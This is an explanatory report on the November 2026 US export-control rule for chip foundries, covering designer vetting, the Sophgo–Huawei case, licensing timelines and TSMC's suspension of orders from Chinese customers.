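The 16/14 nm threshold and the provision that chipmakers cannot rely on customers' performance figures both come from the 2025 foundry rule, though some coverage presented them as new. The headline of Morales's article says that US export rules flag "decade-old 16nm and 14nm nodes" and that "new BIS controls" threaten phone, television and car chips. The article's summary says that under the new rule chipmakers can no longer rely on the performance figures customers give them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence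 Measures*, a law firm's alert on the 2025 rule, already describes the 16/14 nm threshold and its licence requirement.

The presumption had always covered the Chinese television chip that left Taiwan without a licence in October, but the chip's transistor count had exempted it each time, so its designer may never have noticed. The same chip needed a licence in late November, so it is understandable to think that BIS had just introduced the presumption.

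BIS only removed exemptions, so the effects are confined to designers with a link to the listed countries. A new threshold would have affected every foundry customer at 16 nm, including MediaTek and other approved designers. Since the change was to the exemptions, BIS could let ordinary television chips through again by restoring a transistor check with a lower limit, say 5 billion, without moving the threshold or changing anything for larger chips.

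The Straits Times comes closer with its headline that the new rules "close manufacturing loophole", but "loophole" is a loaded word. BIS wrote both exemptions into the 2025 rule deliberately, and a Chinese designer of television chips who used them was doing what the rule allowed.

### Terms and dates

The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules used "AI". A footnote attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Only the term changed. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is what BIS used to call an advanced AI chip, and it does not have to run a system more capable than a human. "AI" still appears in the name of the AI Diffusion Rule, so a reader who searches the document for "AI" may find that rule's repeal and miss the new controls.

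Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. The sixtieth day after publication is 18 January, a federal holiday, which probably explains the extra day. A foundry that wants to describe particular customers or chips can file a confidential version together with a public one.

Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day clause for goods already in transit, which would run until 19 December 2026. Such clauses in BIS rules normally let goods that were aboard a carrier under an actual order on the effective date finish their journey on the old terms. They would not normally help a customer whose wafers were still in the factory. An advanced chip takes around three months to make, so on 19 November a foundry could have had a full quarter's production for Chinese customers under way that it could no longer deliver without a licence.

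## Checking who designed the chip and who owns the designer

For designers with a link to China or the other listed countries, the only exemption left is a data sheet from an approved or authorized designer. A foundry now has to find out which company designed the chip, what status that company has with BIS, and who owns it, because measuring the die is no longer enough to clear such an order. These facts are harder to establish than a transistor count, since a foundry learns who owns a customer mainly from the customer itself and company registers.

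### Approved designers

BIS put 33 companies on its first list of approved designers in January 2025. Twenty-six are American, counting the US arm of the British arms maker BAE Systems. They include Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Tesla and Boeing. The other seven are MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Sony and Mitsubishi of Japan, and Infineon, NXP and Nokia of Europe. The first list had no South Korean companies. The Straits Times reports that the list still has no mainland Chinese firms.

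BIS and other agencies chose these companies for their record of complying with export controls and their long history of buying advanced chips, among other things. Any other designer has to apply by e-mail and supply:

- its addresses, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to a government or military organisation
- the advanced logic chips it expects to design, with their performance, control-list classification and intended uses
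- a description of how it will keep the required records
- a signed promise to follow the rules and to let US officials carry out on-site reviews

The End-User Review Committee, which includes several US agencies, decides on the application. It considers the company's compliance record and business relationships, and how well the company's home country controls exports. If the committee refuses, the company faces no new licence requirement and can apply again. An approved company must tell BIS if control of it changes, and BIS can suspend or revoke the status.

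A company cannot apply if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, so even a Chinese designer with a clean record is excluded. BIS excludes these companies because they might come under "significant pressure" to give foundries false information.

### Authorized designers

Authorized status is for designers that are not on the list but are headquartered in Taiwan or an allied country. Until the end of 2026, they can get it without applying to BIS. The foundry checks that the designer meets the conditions and then reports to BIS.

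The foundry has to complete a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Some cover signs of a shell company, such as the lack of a website, a phone number whose country code doesn't match the company's address, or records showing only a few employees at a supposedly large firm. Others concern the order, such as whether the quantity is too large for a company of that size, whether the designer is overpaying, and whether the money comes from a country that has nothing to do with the deal. The form also covers whether the designer shares senior managers with companies on US sanctions and export-control lists.

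One question is whether any company in the designer's corporate hierarchy, including subsidiaries, is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Many legitimate Taiwanese and American designers have a Chinese subsidiary and would have to answer yes. The foundry must treat a yes as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, but a yes does not disqualify the designer.

Most of these questions would expose a hastily assembled shell company, but a front with a real office, some engineers and a plausible product could answer nearly all of them convincingly. The screening therefore depends heavily on whether the foundry finds the true owner.

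Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the form and the names and quantities of the actual or presumed 3A090.a chips it sold to each authorized designer. The report covering the first weeks of the November 2026 rule runs to 31 January 2027 and is due about a month later.

| | Approved designer | Authorized designer |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the status | US agencies, after an application or on their own initiative | No one individually; the designer meets set criteria |
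| Permitted headquarters | Anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries | Taiwan and Country Groups A:1 and A:5 |
| Quarterly reports by the foundry | No | Yes |
| Duration | Until BIS changes or revokes it | Tied to an application after 31 December 2026 |

Foundries must keep checking both kinds of customer. An approved designer can still misstate a chip's performance, but BIS considers this less likely because it has vetted the company.

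### The deadline of 31 December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended authorized status as a temporary step toward the approved list. In April 2026 it extended the application deadline to 31 December because, according to its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), companies needed more time to apply and the agency needed more time to process the applications. BIS estimated that the extension would bring in 75 more requests and lead to 20 more approved designers. These are rough figures for a paperwork assessment, but they suggest that BIS did not expect to approve every applicant.

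After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied, and the status lapses 180 days after the application, even if BIS has not decided by then. A company that applies on the last day would keep the status until 29 June 2027.

The wording creates a problem for companies that applied early. For a designer that applied on 1 June 2026, the 180 days ended on 28 November. Read literally, the text would leave this company without any status on 1 January, while a competitor that waited until December would have six more months. The BIS summary says instead that applicants "may be considered" authorized for 180 days after the deadline, which would treat both companies alike. A designer with a pending application would benefit from a written answer from BIS. The summary of the November rule does not mention any change to the deadline.

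If a South Korean designer with no links to the listed countries misses the deadline, it can still use the transistor checks, so little would change for a chip with 20 billion transistors. A chip with 50 billion transistors fails those checks, and the foundry must presume that it is an AI chip even if the designer's data sheet shows otherwise. Delivering that chip to South Korea would apparently still need no licence, but the foundry would need one if the designer wants the wafers packaged in Malaysia, which is now on the list of destinations. The licence exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing does not cover this designer's chips.

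### Headquarters and ultimate parents

Whether a designer counts as Chinese under the rules depends on where it is located, where it is headquartered, and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. If a Shanghai group owns a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns a design house in Dublin, the Dublin company has a Chinese ultimate parent.

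Since November 2023, BIS has also applied the headquarters test to recipients of advanced AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations. When BIS decided not to enforce that rule, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring explain.

About a year later, the guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it had not, even for subsidiaries in third countries. In June, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also covers servers and other products containing the chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips had been exported in the meantime. Data centres that already had such chips did not have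 to stop using them.

A foundry therefore learns little from a customer's registered address. A chip presumed to belong in 3A090.a needs a licence whether it is going to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Munich or to the parent in Shanghai.

The test is less clear when ownership is divided or the owner is an individual. A Chinese fund with 30 per cent of a Japanese designer would not normally be its ultimate parent. A Chinese citizen who personally owns a designer in Japan isn't a company with a headquarters, so the literal wording may not cover that designer. The November rule partly addresses this. According to BIS's summary, foundries must investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, so they have to look for Chinese shareholders even where their stake would not by itself make the designer Chinese. BIS doesn't say in the summary what size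 of stake should stop an order.

### The checks TSMC now requires

TSMC has told its staff to look more closely at customers with possible Chinese links, according to the two people who described its guidance to Reuters. The Straits Times lists these subjects:

- operating locations
- parent companies
- major shareholders, since a large Chinese stake may be a sign of control that the company structure does not show
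- packaging providers
- shipping routes, where a detour may point to a hidden buyer

The checks also cover orders placed through overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. Designers in most of these places can have authorized status or use a transistor check, so a Chinese company would have good reason to look for a front there.

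Reuters did not report how large a shareholding TSMC considers major or what documents it accepts as proof. The documents matter because a shareholder register may name only a nominee who holds the shares for someone else.

Taiwan's government has had the same difficulty with companies on its own territory. Hale (2026), in *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership*, reports that it was investigating 166 cases in September. These may not all involve chip designers, but the number suggests that a Taiwanese headquarters, one of the qualifications for authorized status, is weak evidence of Taiwanese ownership.

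### A Chinese-owned designer registered in Singapore

Suppose a designer registered in Singapore, with an office and 40 engineers there, orders a 7 nm chip with 20 billion transistors from TSMC. A holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns the designer, and a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company.

TSMC would first look for the designer on the approved list and not find it. The designer cannot apply, because its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Its Singaporean headquarters also rules out authorized status. The chip is well under the limit of 30 billion transistors, but the designer can no longer rely on the transistor checks, because its location and its parent each disqualify it. TSMC must therefore treat the chip as a 3A090.a product, and delivering it to the designer requires a licence.

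If the Shenzhen company hides its interest by having a Singaporean businessman hold the shares in his name, TSMC finds no Chinese parent. This gains the designer nothing at this stage, because it is still in Singapore, so it cannot use the transistor checks and the chip needs a licence to go there. The deception could help later, if the designer applies for a licence or for approved status as a supposedly independent company, but then both TSMC and US officials would examine its ownership.

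This is how the November rule deals with the Southeast Asian front companies that 이 describes. BIS no longer relies on the foundry to find out who is behind a small Singaporean designer, so honest designers in Singapore also have to apply for a licence.

The Shenzhen company would do better to set up its front in Japan, provided TSMC fails to find the Chinese owner. A Japanese designer can pass the transistor check with the same chip. Until 31 December it can also claim authorized status, agree to the reporting and supply its own data sheet, which would let it order a larger chip and understate the chip's performance. From January it could claim that status only if it had applied for approved status and disclosed its owners to BIS, but it could still use the transistor check for smaller chips.

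### How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei through Sophgo

The best-known failure of these checks came to light in October 2024. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to see how they were made, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor for data centres, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US controls on the company, and observers had assumed that the Chinese foundry SMIC was making the 910B.

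TechInsights told TSMC what it had found before publishing, and TSMC informed the US Commerce Department, Reuters reported. TSMC compared the die with its customers' designs, found that it matched one Sophgo had ordered, and suspended shipments to the company. Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a report to prove this.

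#### Why the checks missed it

Sophgo was openly a Chinese company. Before 2025 that was no obstacle, because a foundry could make a 7 nm chip for most Chinese companies if the chip was below the performance thresholds. TSMC failed to establish that the chip was above those thresholds and that the buyer was Huawei.

The 910B is usually said to perform 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second and to have a die of roughly 665 mm². That speed gives it a TPP of 5,120, enough to put it in 3A090.a. At the A100's density, the die would contain about 44 billion transistors, fewer than the 50 billion in BIS's old warning sign. The sign also required high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei could have added after the dies left TSMC. It is unclear what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's performance.

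Sophgo's orders were also suspicious because the die was very large and designed for AI, and only a major supplier of AI hardware would need so many. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters in 2025 that TSMC should not have made such a chip for a company headquartered in China, given the risk that it would end up with a company like Huawei.

The 2025 foundry rule would have stopped the order without any investigation, because 44 billion transistors is over the limit. The November rule would stop it because Sophgo is Chinese. Neither rule would necessarily stop a company that ordered smaller dies and used a Japanese or Taiwanese front to hide its Chinese owner.

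#### How many dies Huawei received

In March 2025, Gregory Allen of CSIS estimated the number of dies at more than two million. Heim's estimate is nearly three million. TSMC has not published its own figure.

A rough calculation supports the order of magnitude. A standard wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm², so two to three million dies would take between 25,000 and 37,500 wafers if every die worked. At around $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, Sophgo would have paid $250 million to $375 million, plus the cost of extra wafers to make up for defective dies.

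Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two such dies in one package, so the stock would have been enough for 1 million to 1.5 million of those processors, minus any losses in packaging. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. At that rate, the dies Huawei got through a single TSMC customer were equal to several years of production.

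#### What followed

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips made at 7 nm or below to Chinese customers. In January 2025, alongside the foundry rule, BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore. The official reason was that the companies had contributed to chips that "further China's development of advanced weapons systems", according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

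BIS also investigated TSMC. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a maximum of $1 billion would imply sales of about $500 million. That fits the rough calculation if about a quarter to half of the dies were defective. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei, the largest standalone penalty BIS had imposed at the time.

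TSMC said it was cooperating. In its annual report for 2024, it argued that a foundry's position in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final users of its chips. That may count in TSMC's favour when BIS sets a penalty, but BIS can impose civil fines without proving that a company knew it was breaking the rules.

The status of the investigation in late 2026 is unclear. BIS usually has five years to seek civil penalties, which gives it until 2028 for shipments made in 2023 and until 2029 for those made in 2024.

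## Applying for a US export licence

If no exemption applies, a foundry needs a licence from BIS to deliver an advanced chip to a Chinese designer. It cannot use licence exceptions, which let a company ship a controlled item without applying for a licence, because those for 3A090.a chips exclude either data-centre products or customers in China.

### Who applies, and with what

The company that ships the chip is responsible for getting the licence. If an outside packaging company sends the finished chips to China, a licence has to cover that shipment too.

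Press reports differ on who must obtain the licence. 박 writes that the foundry needs the US government's permission, while The Straits Times reports that TSMC will halt the affected jobs unless its customers get licences. Both can be right, because US regulations allow either the seller or the buyer to apply when goods ship between two foreign countries. TSMC has good reason to leave the application to the designer, which knows the chip and its buyers best, though the designer will need some technical details from TSMC.

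BIS estimates that the form takes an average of 29.7 minutes to complete. The applicant identifies the buyer, any intermediaries and the end user, describes the chip and its use, states the quantity and value, and attaches technical documents. These can include a Chinese designer's data sheet, which cannot overcome the presumption but which officials can read when they decide on the licence.

A licence normally lasts four years and covers a stated quantity and value. A designer that makes the same television chip for several years might therefore need only one licence if it asks for enough units at the start, but it would need to apply again for a new chip.

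### Agencies and deadlines

BIS shares the decision with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. An executive order from 1995 sets the timetable, which starts when BIS registers the application:

- BIS has 9 days to act on the application itself or refer it to the other departments.
- Those departments have 30 days from the referral to recommend approval or refusal.
- If they disagree, the case goes to a committee whose chair has 14 days to decide. A department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president.
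- The government must decide the case or send it to the president within 90 days of registration.

An application that everyone agrees on should therefore take about 39 days, and a disputed one up to 90. But these totals exclude several kinds of delay, such as the time US officials take to check the buyer's premises. In China, they need the government's cooperation for such a visit, so a case can last well beyond 90 days without breaking the timetable.

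Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023, when it refused 2 per cent of about 38,000 applications. That average covers all kinds of goods and destinations, and few of those cases were probably as sensitive as an advanced chip for China. In the same article, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck at BIS, a backlog that one US official called the longest in more than 30 years. Unless BIS has become much faster since then, an application in late 2026 will probably take longer than 38 days.

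Political decisions can matter more than the timetable. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weakened AI processor designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia said in July that the government had assured it that it would get licences. BIS issued the first ones in August, about four months after the requirement began, even though Nvidia is a large American company with access to the White House.

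### Where BIS presumes denial

For 3A090.a chips bound for China, the usual policy is a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The current wording, introduced on 15 January 2026 by BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), makes an exception for certain AI chips by having officials review some exports "from the United States" case by case. Officials still presume denial for chips shipped to China from any other country, and for chips shipped to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere.

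An application to ship a chip directly from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to a designer in Shanghai therefore faces a presumption of denial. Formally, this presumption applies equally to a 16 nm television chip and an AI processor.

In its summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS announces no softer policy for such chips. The case-by-case review it promises there is for chips going to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. But BIS describes the purpose of the foundry provisions as "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use foreign factories. That wording suggests BIS wants to see the orders and choose among them, which would leave room to approve harmless chips.

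### The January 2026 exception

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to China, and AMD could sell its MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. BIS wrote the January rule to carry this out. The rule made chips eligible for case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

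Those limits are high. The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800 in 3A090.a. A phone chip that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 320. On performance alone, nearly every chip that TSMC has stopped delivering to Chinese designers would qualify easily.

The other conditions are the problem. Because the exception covers only exports from the United States, a chip made abroad would first have to enter the country, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. According to BIS, the chip must also have been on sale there when the rule appeared, which rules out anything designed since. The applicant then has to certify, among other things, that:

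- exports to China and Macau will not exceed half the number of units shipped to customers for use in the United States
- the exports will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that similar or better chips for American users would need
- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test samples from every shipment there
- the recipient will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use

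The sales limit alone excludes most Chinese designs, because a designer may export to China only half as many chips as it sells for use in the United States. A designer with no US sales can export none, and one that wanted to deliver 20 million phone chips to China would first have to sell 40 million in the United States. The condition on foundry capacity is hardly easier to meet, since a Chinese order at an advanced node uses production lines that American chip companies also want.

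The exception helps Chinese companies buy Nvidia's and AMD's processors, but it offers almost nothing to a Chinese company that wants TSMC to make its own. BIS wrote the conditions for American products with an established US market, and it expected only about 100 additional applications a year. The policy does not exclude chips because a Chinese company designed them. A Chinese designer with large American sales of an older chip could, in theory, send a batch through a US laboratory and apply through an American exporter.

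The licensing rules also treat some powerful chips more leniently than much weaker ones. An H200 shipped from the United States to a data centre in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, while a television chip with a tiny fraction of its performance, shipped from Taiwan to the same city, faces a presumption of denial. Pillsbury notes that "corporate structure alone can disqualify a license application" from the more lenient review. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Munich, for example, cannot get case-by-case review even if the chips come from the United States.

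### Can a phone chip escape by its true classification?

A phone chip with a TPP of 320 does not meet the criteria of 3A090.a, but a Chinese designer cannot supply any proof of this that would let the foundry ship the chip without a licence. Morales's article presents the rule as requiring designers to prove that their chips comply, which wrongly implies that a Chinese designer's proof could count.

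The text of the 2025 foundry rule strongly suggests that a licence is needed. BIS allows a company to overcome the presumption "in any of the following three ways", and demonstrating the chip's real performance is not one of them unless a trusted designer does it. The November rule did not add another way.

TSMC could argue that it can overcome the presumption by testing the finished chip itself and measuring a TPP of 320. Evidence can normally defeat a legal presumption, and the rule expressly forbids a foundry only from relying on the word of the customer or another party to the sale. With its own test, TSMC would be relying on its own knowledge. But if any convincing test were enough, BIS would not have needed to list three ways to overcome the presumption or to set transistor limits for two of them. A foundry that shipped chips on the basis of its own test would risk a large penalty to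 save one customer a few months.

An official answer from BIS would be safer. Any company can ask BIS to classify a product, and the regulations allow 14 days for a reply. It can also ask for an advisory opinion, which should take 30 days. BIS recommends either an advisory opinion or a licence application when a foundry cannot resolve a warning sign about an order. The 2025 rule does not list an official classification as a way to overcome the presumption, though BIS seems unlikely to punish a foundry for shipping a chip that BIS itself had classified as outside 3A090.a. A cautious foundry would want BIS to confirm in writing that it may ship without a licence.

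TSMC also cannot avoid the licence requirement by selling through a distributor in Japan, even though the presumption does not bind distributors. US rules treat goods that only pass through a country as exports to their final destination. If TSMC knows that the chips are going to Shanghai, it needs a licence from the start.

### The prospects for phone chips

According to 박, an anonymous industry source told the Financial Times that the US government would probably license chips for consumer smartphones, but that delays in the process could disrupt production considerably. The prediction is plausible, since BIS did not set out to stop phone chips and officials can identify them from the data sheet. But approval would depend on officials' willingness to depart from a written presumption of denial, so a designer could not plan a product around it as it could around a published policy of approval.

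BIS could license these chips as a group. It already uses temporary general licences, which permit a whole class of shipments without individual applications, for some parts of chipmaking equipment. A similar licence for packages with, say, fewer than 10 billion transistors and no HBM would release most phone and television chips.

BIS has also made exceptions for particular products. The 2025 foundry rule did not apply to any item that BIS had exempted, during the previous twelve months, from a licence requirement imposed by individual notice. The order that TSMC received in November 2024 appears to have been such a notice, so BIS may have already examined and released chips from some of TSMC's Chinese customers. It is unclear whether those releases remain valid under the November 2026 rule.

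Companies will learn little in the first weeks about how BIS treats applications. Even if a designer applied on 19 November and every department agreed, the normal timetable would run until 28 December. BIS could issue clarifications sooner, since it answered questions about its May guidance within weeks of issuing it. Companies can also ask BIS questions in their comments on the new rule, as the US chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), did on the original foundry provisions, but comments do not suspend the rule.

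### One delayed order

Suppose TSMC started a batch of 7 nm phone chips for a Chinese designer on 5 October 2026. Making the wafers takes three months, and packaging the chips, which TSMC does itself, takes another two weeks, so the designer expects delivery on 18 January 2027. On 19 November TSMC stops the work with the wafers half finished. The designer spends the next twelve days collecting documents, and BIS registers the licence application on 1 December.

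BIS refers the application by 10 December, and the other departments have until 9 January to respond. The licence could arrive on 9 January if they agree, but it arrives on 1 March if they argue for as long as the timetable allows. The delivery date also depends on whether the foundry stops work or keeps processing the wafers while it waits for the licence.

| Licence issued | Delivery if the foundry stops work | Delivery if the foundry keeps working |
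|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2027 | 10 March | 18 January, as planned |
| 1 March 2027 | 30 April | 1 March |

If the licence arrives promptly, the whole 51-day delay comes from the decision to stop work. The chips would not have been ready before 18 January anyway, and TSMC could have finished them while waiting because the licence requirement applies to the shipment. But chips already packaged on 19 November are delayed for the entire wait for the licence, whatever TSMC does.

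Continuing is risky, though, because if BIS refuses the licence, the foundry is left with chips made to one customer's design that it cannot deliver to that customer. A batch of 2,000 wafers at around $10,000 each would cost $20 million. The designer could offer to pay for the wafers even if the licence never comes. That may be cheaper than missing a product launch if the wafers are for a phone chip, which officials will probably approve, but the designer of an AI chip would probably never receive the wafers it paid for.

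## What TSMC suspended and what it still allows

TSMC is holding back finished chips and has halted affected orders at 16 nm and below until the customer obtains a US licence, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Chinese designers can generally still order chips at 28 nm and 40 nm if the chips use no HBM and need no advanced packaging. TSMC would therefore accept a 28 nm television chip that uses ordinary memory on the circuit board, but not the same chip at 16 nm or a 28 nm AI processor with a stack of HBM beside it. Reuters names only the 28 nm and 40 nm nodes, but older processes are presumably open too, since nothing in the rule gives TSMC a reason to refuse a 65 nm order.

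TSMC told Reuters by e-mail on 20 November that it "is aware of and will comply with" the new BIS regulations "as applicable". It declined to comment on market rumours and did not confirm the halt, the limit to older nodes or the name of any customer.

### TSMC's terms and the rule

The rule concerns shipments. TSMC's guidance covers whole orders, and in several places it is stricter.

| Subject | November 2026 rule | TSMC's guidance |
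|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip for a Chinese designer | Licence needed before delivery | Order halted until the customer has a licence |
| Dividing line | 16/14 nm and below, or non-planar transistors at any node | 16 nm and below |
| Planar chip at 28 nm or 40 nm | Outside the presumption | Accepted, with two conditions |
| HBM beside a 28 nm chip | Presumption still does not apply, but HBM has its own controls | Refused |
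| Advanced packaging of 28 nm chips | No general restriction | Refused |
| Customer checks | Foundry must investigate Chinese ownership or control | Also cover packaging providers and shipping routes |

TSMC's cutoff is the one the rule requires. Its 16 nm process was its first with non-planar transistors, so the rule's two conditions cover the same TSMC chips. TSMC also sells a 22 nm process, a shrunken version of its planar 28 nm process. The presumption does not cover the 22 nm process, and Reuters does not mention it. TSMC often groups the two together, so "28 nm" in the guidance may include both.

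TSMC goes further by stopping production, which the law would let it continue while the customer waits for a licence.

The HBM condition probably comes from the separate controls on the memory itself. It has no basis in the presumption, which depends on how a foundry made the logic die. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, an alert from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs on the December 2024 measures, describes the inclusion of HBM as a way to close potential loopholes. Morrison Foerster notes that HBM now has its own control-list entry, 3A090.c. A Chinese designer might therefore need a licence to buy the memory even if it needed none for the processor.

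The condition ruling out advanced packaging is harder to trace to any provision, but it saves TSMC from having to work out a package's total performance. A 28 nm product still belongs in 3A090.a if its TPP reaches 4,800. Google's first AI processor, a 28 nm chip from 2015, performs 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 736. Seven such dies in one package would have a TPP of 5,152 and need a licence for China. Before approving such a package, TSMC would have to establish its performance, and for a Chinese customer's design it would again depend largely on the customer's figures.

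Reuters does not report where TSMC draws the line between ordinary and advanced packaging. Some inexpensive camera and television chips are packaged with an ordinary memory die, connected by fine wires. TSMC would have little reason to refuse this old, cheap technique, but the guidance may not distinguish it from advanced packaging.

### Why TSMC would be stricter than it has to be

TSMC has already risked a large fine over the Sophgo dies that reached Huawei. The export prohibitions that BIS threatens in the November rule would be worse than a fine because TSMC depends on American machines.

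The Sophgo affair also showed TSMC how much work it takes to clean up after a bad order. The Information reported in late 2024 that TSMC had searched employee emails and chip design documents to review its Chinese customers. It cut off several with suspicious orders and destroyed their wafers, according to two people with direct knowledge of the review. A blanket halt at 16 nm is crude, but it spares TSMC from deciding case by case which Chinese orders look suspicious.

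Caution may also cost TSMC little money. In October 2025 DIGITIMES attributed TSMC's record quarterly earnings to strong demand from Apple and Nvidia. If such customers are waiting for advanced production lines, TSMC can resell much of the capacity its Chinese customers lose, though not the wafers already half finished to the Chinese customers' designs.

### Designers outside China

TSMC also put deliveries to several non-Chinese developers on hold, along with several Chinese ones, while it reviewed their compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026). Neither this account nor InternetUA's similar one, *Компанія TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), names the non-Chinese companies or their countries.

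Some designers outside China may also need a licence, because BIS withdrew the transistor checks from designers linked to the other listed countries too. An independent designer in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates can therefore get a 7 nm chip from TSMC only with a licence or approved status. The five countries BIS names are Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Faisal lists Vietnam instead of Brazil, possibly because Vietnam has long been in Country Group D:1.

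Other designers may only be waiting for TSMC to finish its checks. A small Japanese designer with no links to the listed countries can still use a transistor check, but TSMC first has to find out who owns the company. If TSMC finds no such links and the chip passes the check, TSMC can ship it without a licence. The hold might then last days or weeks instead of months.

The accounts of Nikkei's report do not make this difference clear. Faisal writes that foundries must treat every chip beyond the 16/14 nm line as restricted unless its developer is on a US government whitelist. InternetUA adds that a low transistor count and the absence of HBM do not guarantee an exemption. Both statements are true for a designer in Shanghai without a licence, but for a designer in Seoul or Tokyo, a low transistor count verified by the foundry or an approved packaging company is still enough.

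The number of customers may also explain some of the delay. TSMC made 11,878 products for 522 customers in 2024, according to its annual report. Many of those products use older nodes and many customers are well known, but companies had only three days to study the published rule before it took effect.

### The sources for the halt

The Financial Times, Reuters and Nikkei Asia each reported, apparently from their own sources, that TSMC had suspended business with some Chinese customers, so that claim is well supported. The limit to 28 nm and 40 nm and the conditions on HBM and packaging come from Reuters alone. Radio Free Asia's *路透：美国新规堵住芯片制造漏洞 台积电收紧对中国AI芯片限制* (2026) repeats these details but cites only Reuters for them.

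Reuters based those details on two unnamed people who had reviewed TSMC's guidance but may have seen only part of it. Reuters did not explain what "generally" meant. The word could refer to customers that already have licences, or to particular chips that BIS had released from earlier restrictions.

A third person, whom Reuters describes as having direct knowledge, said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm technology before 19 November. Reuters said, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that it could not independently verify the arrangements under which those chips were made. This caveat concerns the earlier production rather than the halt, but it makes the halt's importance harder to judge, because the halt would affect Chinese AI designers less if few of them still had 7 nm production at TSMC.

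The reports also differ on what TSMC suspended. According to DIGITIMES's *美國商務部禁令生效 台積電、三星同步暫停對中客戶出貨部分晶片* (2026), TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers that they would pause deliveries of some processors while licence applications were pending. Reuters describes halted orders. TSMC may have done both, holding finished chips and stopping work on unfinished wafers. Once a licence arrives, a customer waiting for finished chips will get them much sooner than one whose wafers are half done.

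TSMC has not said how many wafers are on hold, for which customers or for how long. Faisal, citing people briefed on the matter, reports that the affected customers include the phone maker Xiaomi and many Chinese developers of car chips. It is unclear whether TSMC has stopped work at its factory in Nanjing, which makes chips at both 16 nm and 28 nm. The US rules also cover transfers within China, so a 16 nm chip made in Nanjing can need a licence even if it never leaves the country.

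On 23 November, InternetUA still described the orders as on hold and said further deliveries depended on TSMC's checks. Faisal gives the deadline for goods already in transit as 21 December rather than 19 December, probably because the 19th is a Saturday.

### How much TSMC earns from China

Customers in China provided 12 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2023 and about 11 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, according to Asia Times. TSMC reported a share of 8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. TSMC assigns revenue by the location of a customer's headquarters, so these figures should include orders that a Chinese group places through a subsidiary abroad, if TSMC knows who owns the subsidiary.

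Sales to Chinese customers were about $2.6 billion in each of those two third quarters. Their share fell because TSMC's total revenue grew from $23.5 billion to $33.1 billion. Supply-chain sources nonetheless told DIGITIMES in October 2025 that orders from Chinese clients had "collapsed". They may have had particular companies in mind, since Sophgo's orders had dropped to zero and the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain's share of TSMC's revenue had shrunk to barely 2 per cent.

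Even 2 per cent of TSMC's revenue would be about $2.4 billion, based on the company's own 2025 forecast of roughly $122 billion. That is roughly a quarter of its revenue from China. A mining chip repeats one cryptographic calculation and is useless for AI, but if the foundry makes it at an advanced node for a Chinese company, the presumption applies to it as it does to any other logic chip.

TSMC does not publish the mix of nodes its Chinese customers buy. About four-fifths of its wafer revenue from all customers in 2025 came from 16 nm and below, a figure that includes a little revenue from 20 nm. If Chinese customers bought the same mix, the halt would affect about $2 billion of sales a quarter, or 6 per cent of the total. The actual figure may well be lower, since earlier restrictions had already removed some of the most advanced Chinese orders.

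### The halt of November 2024

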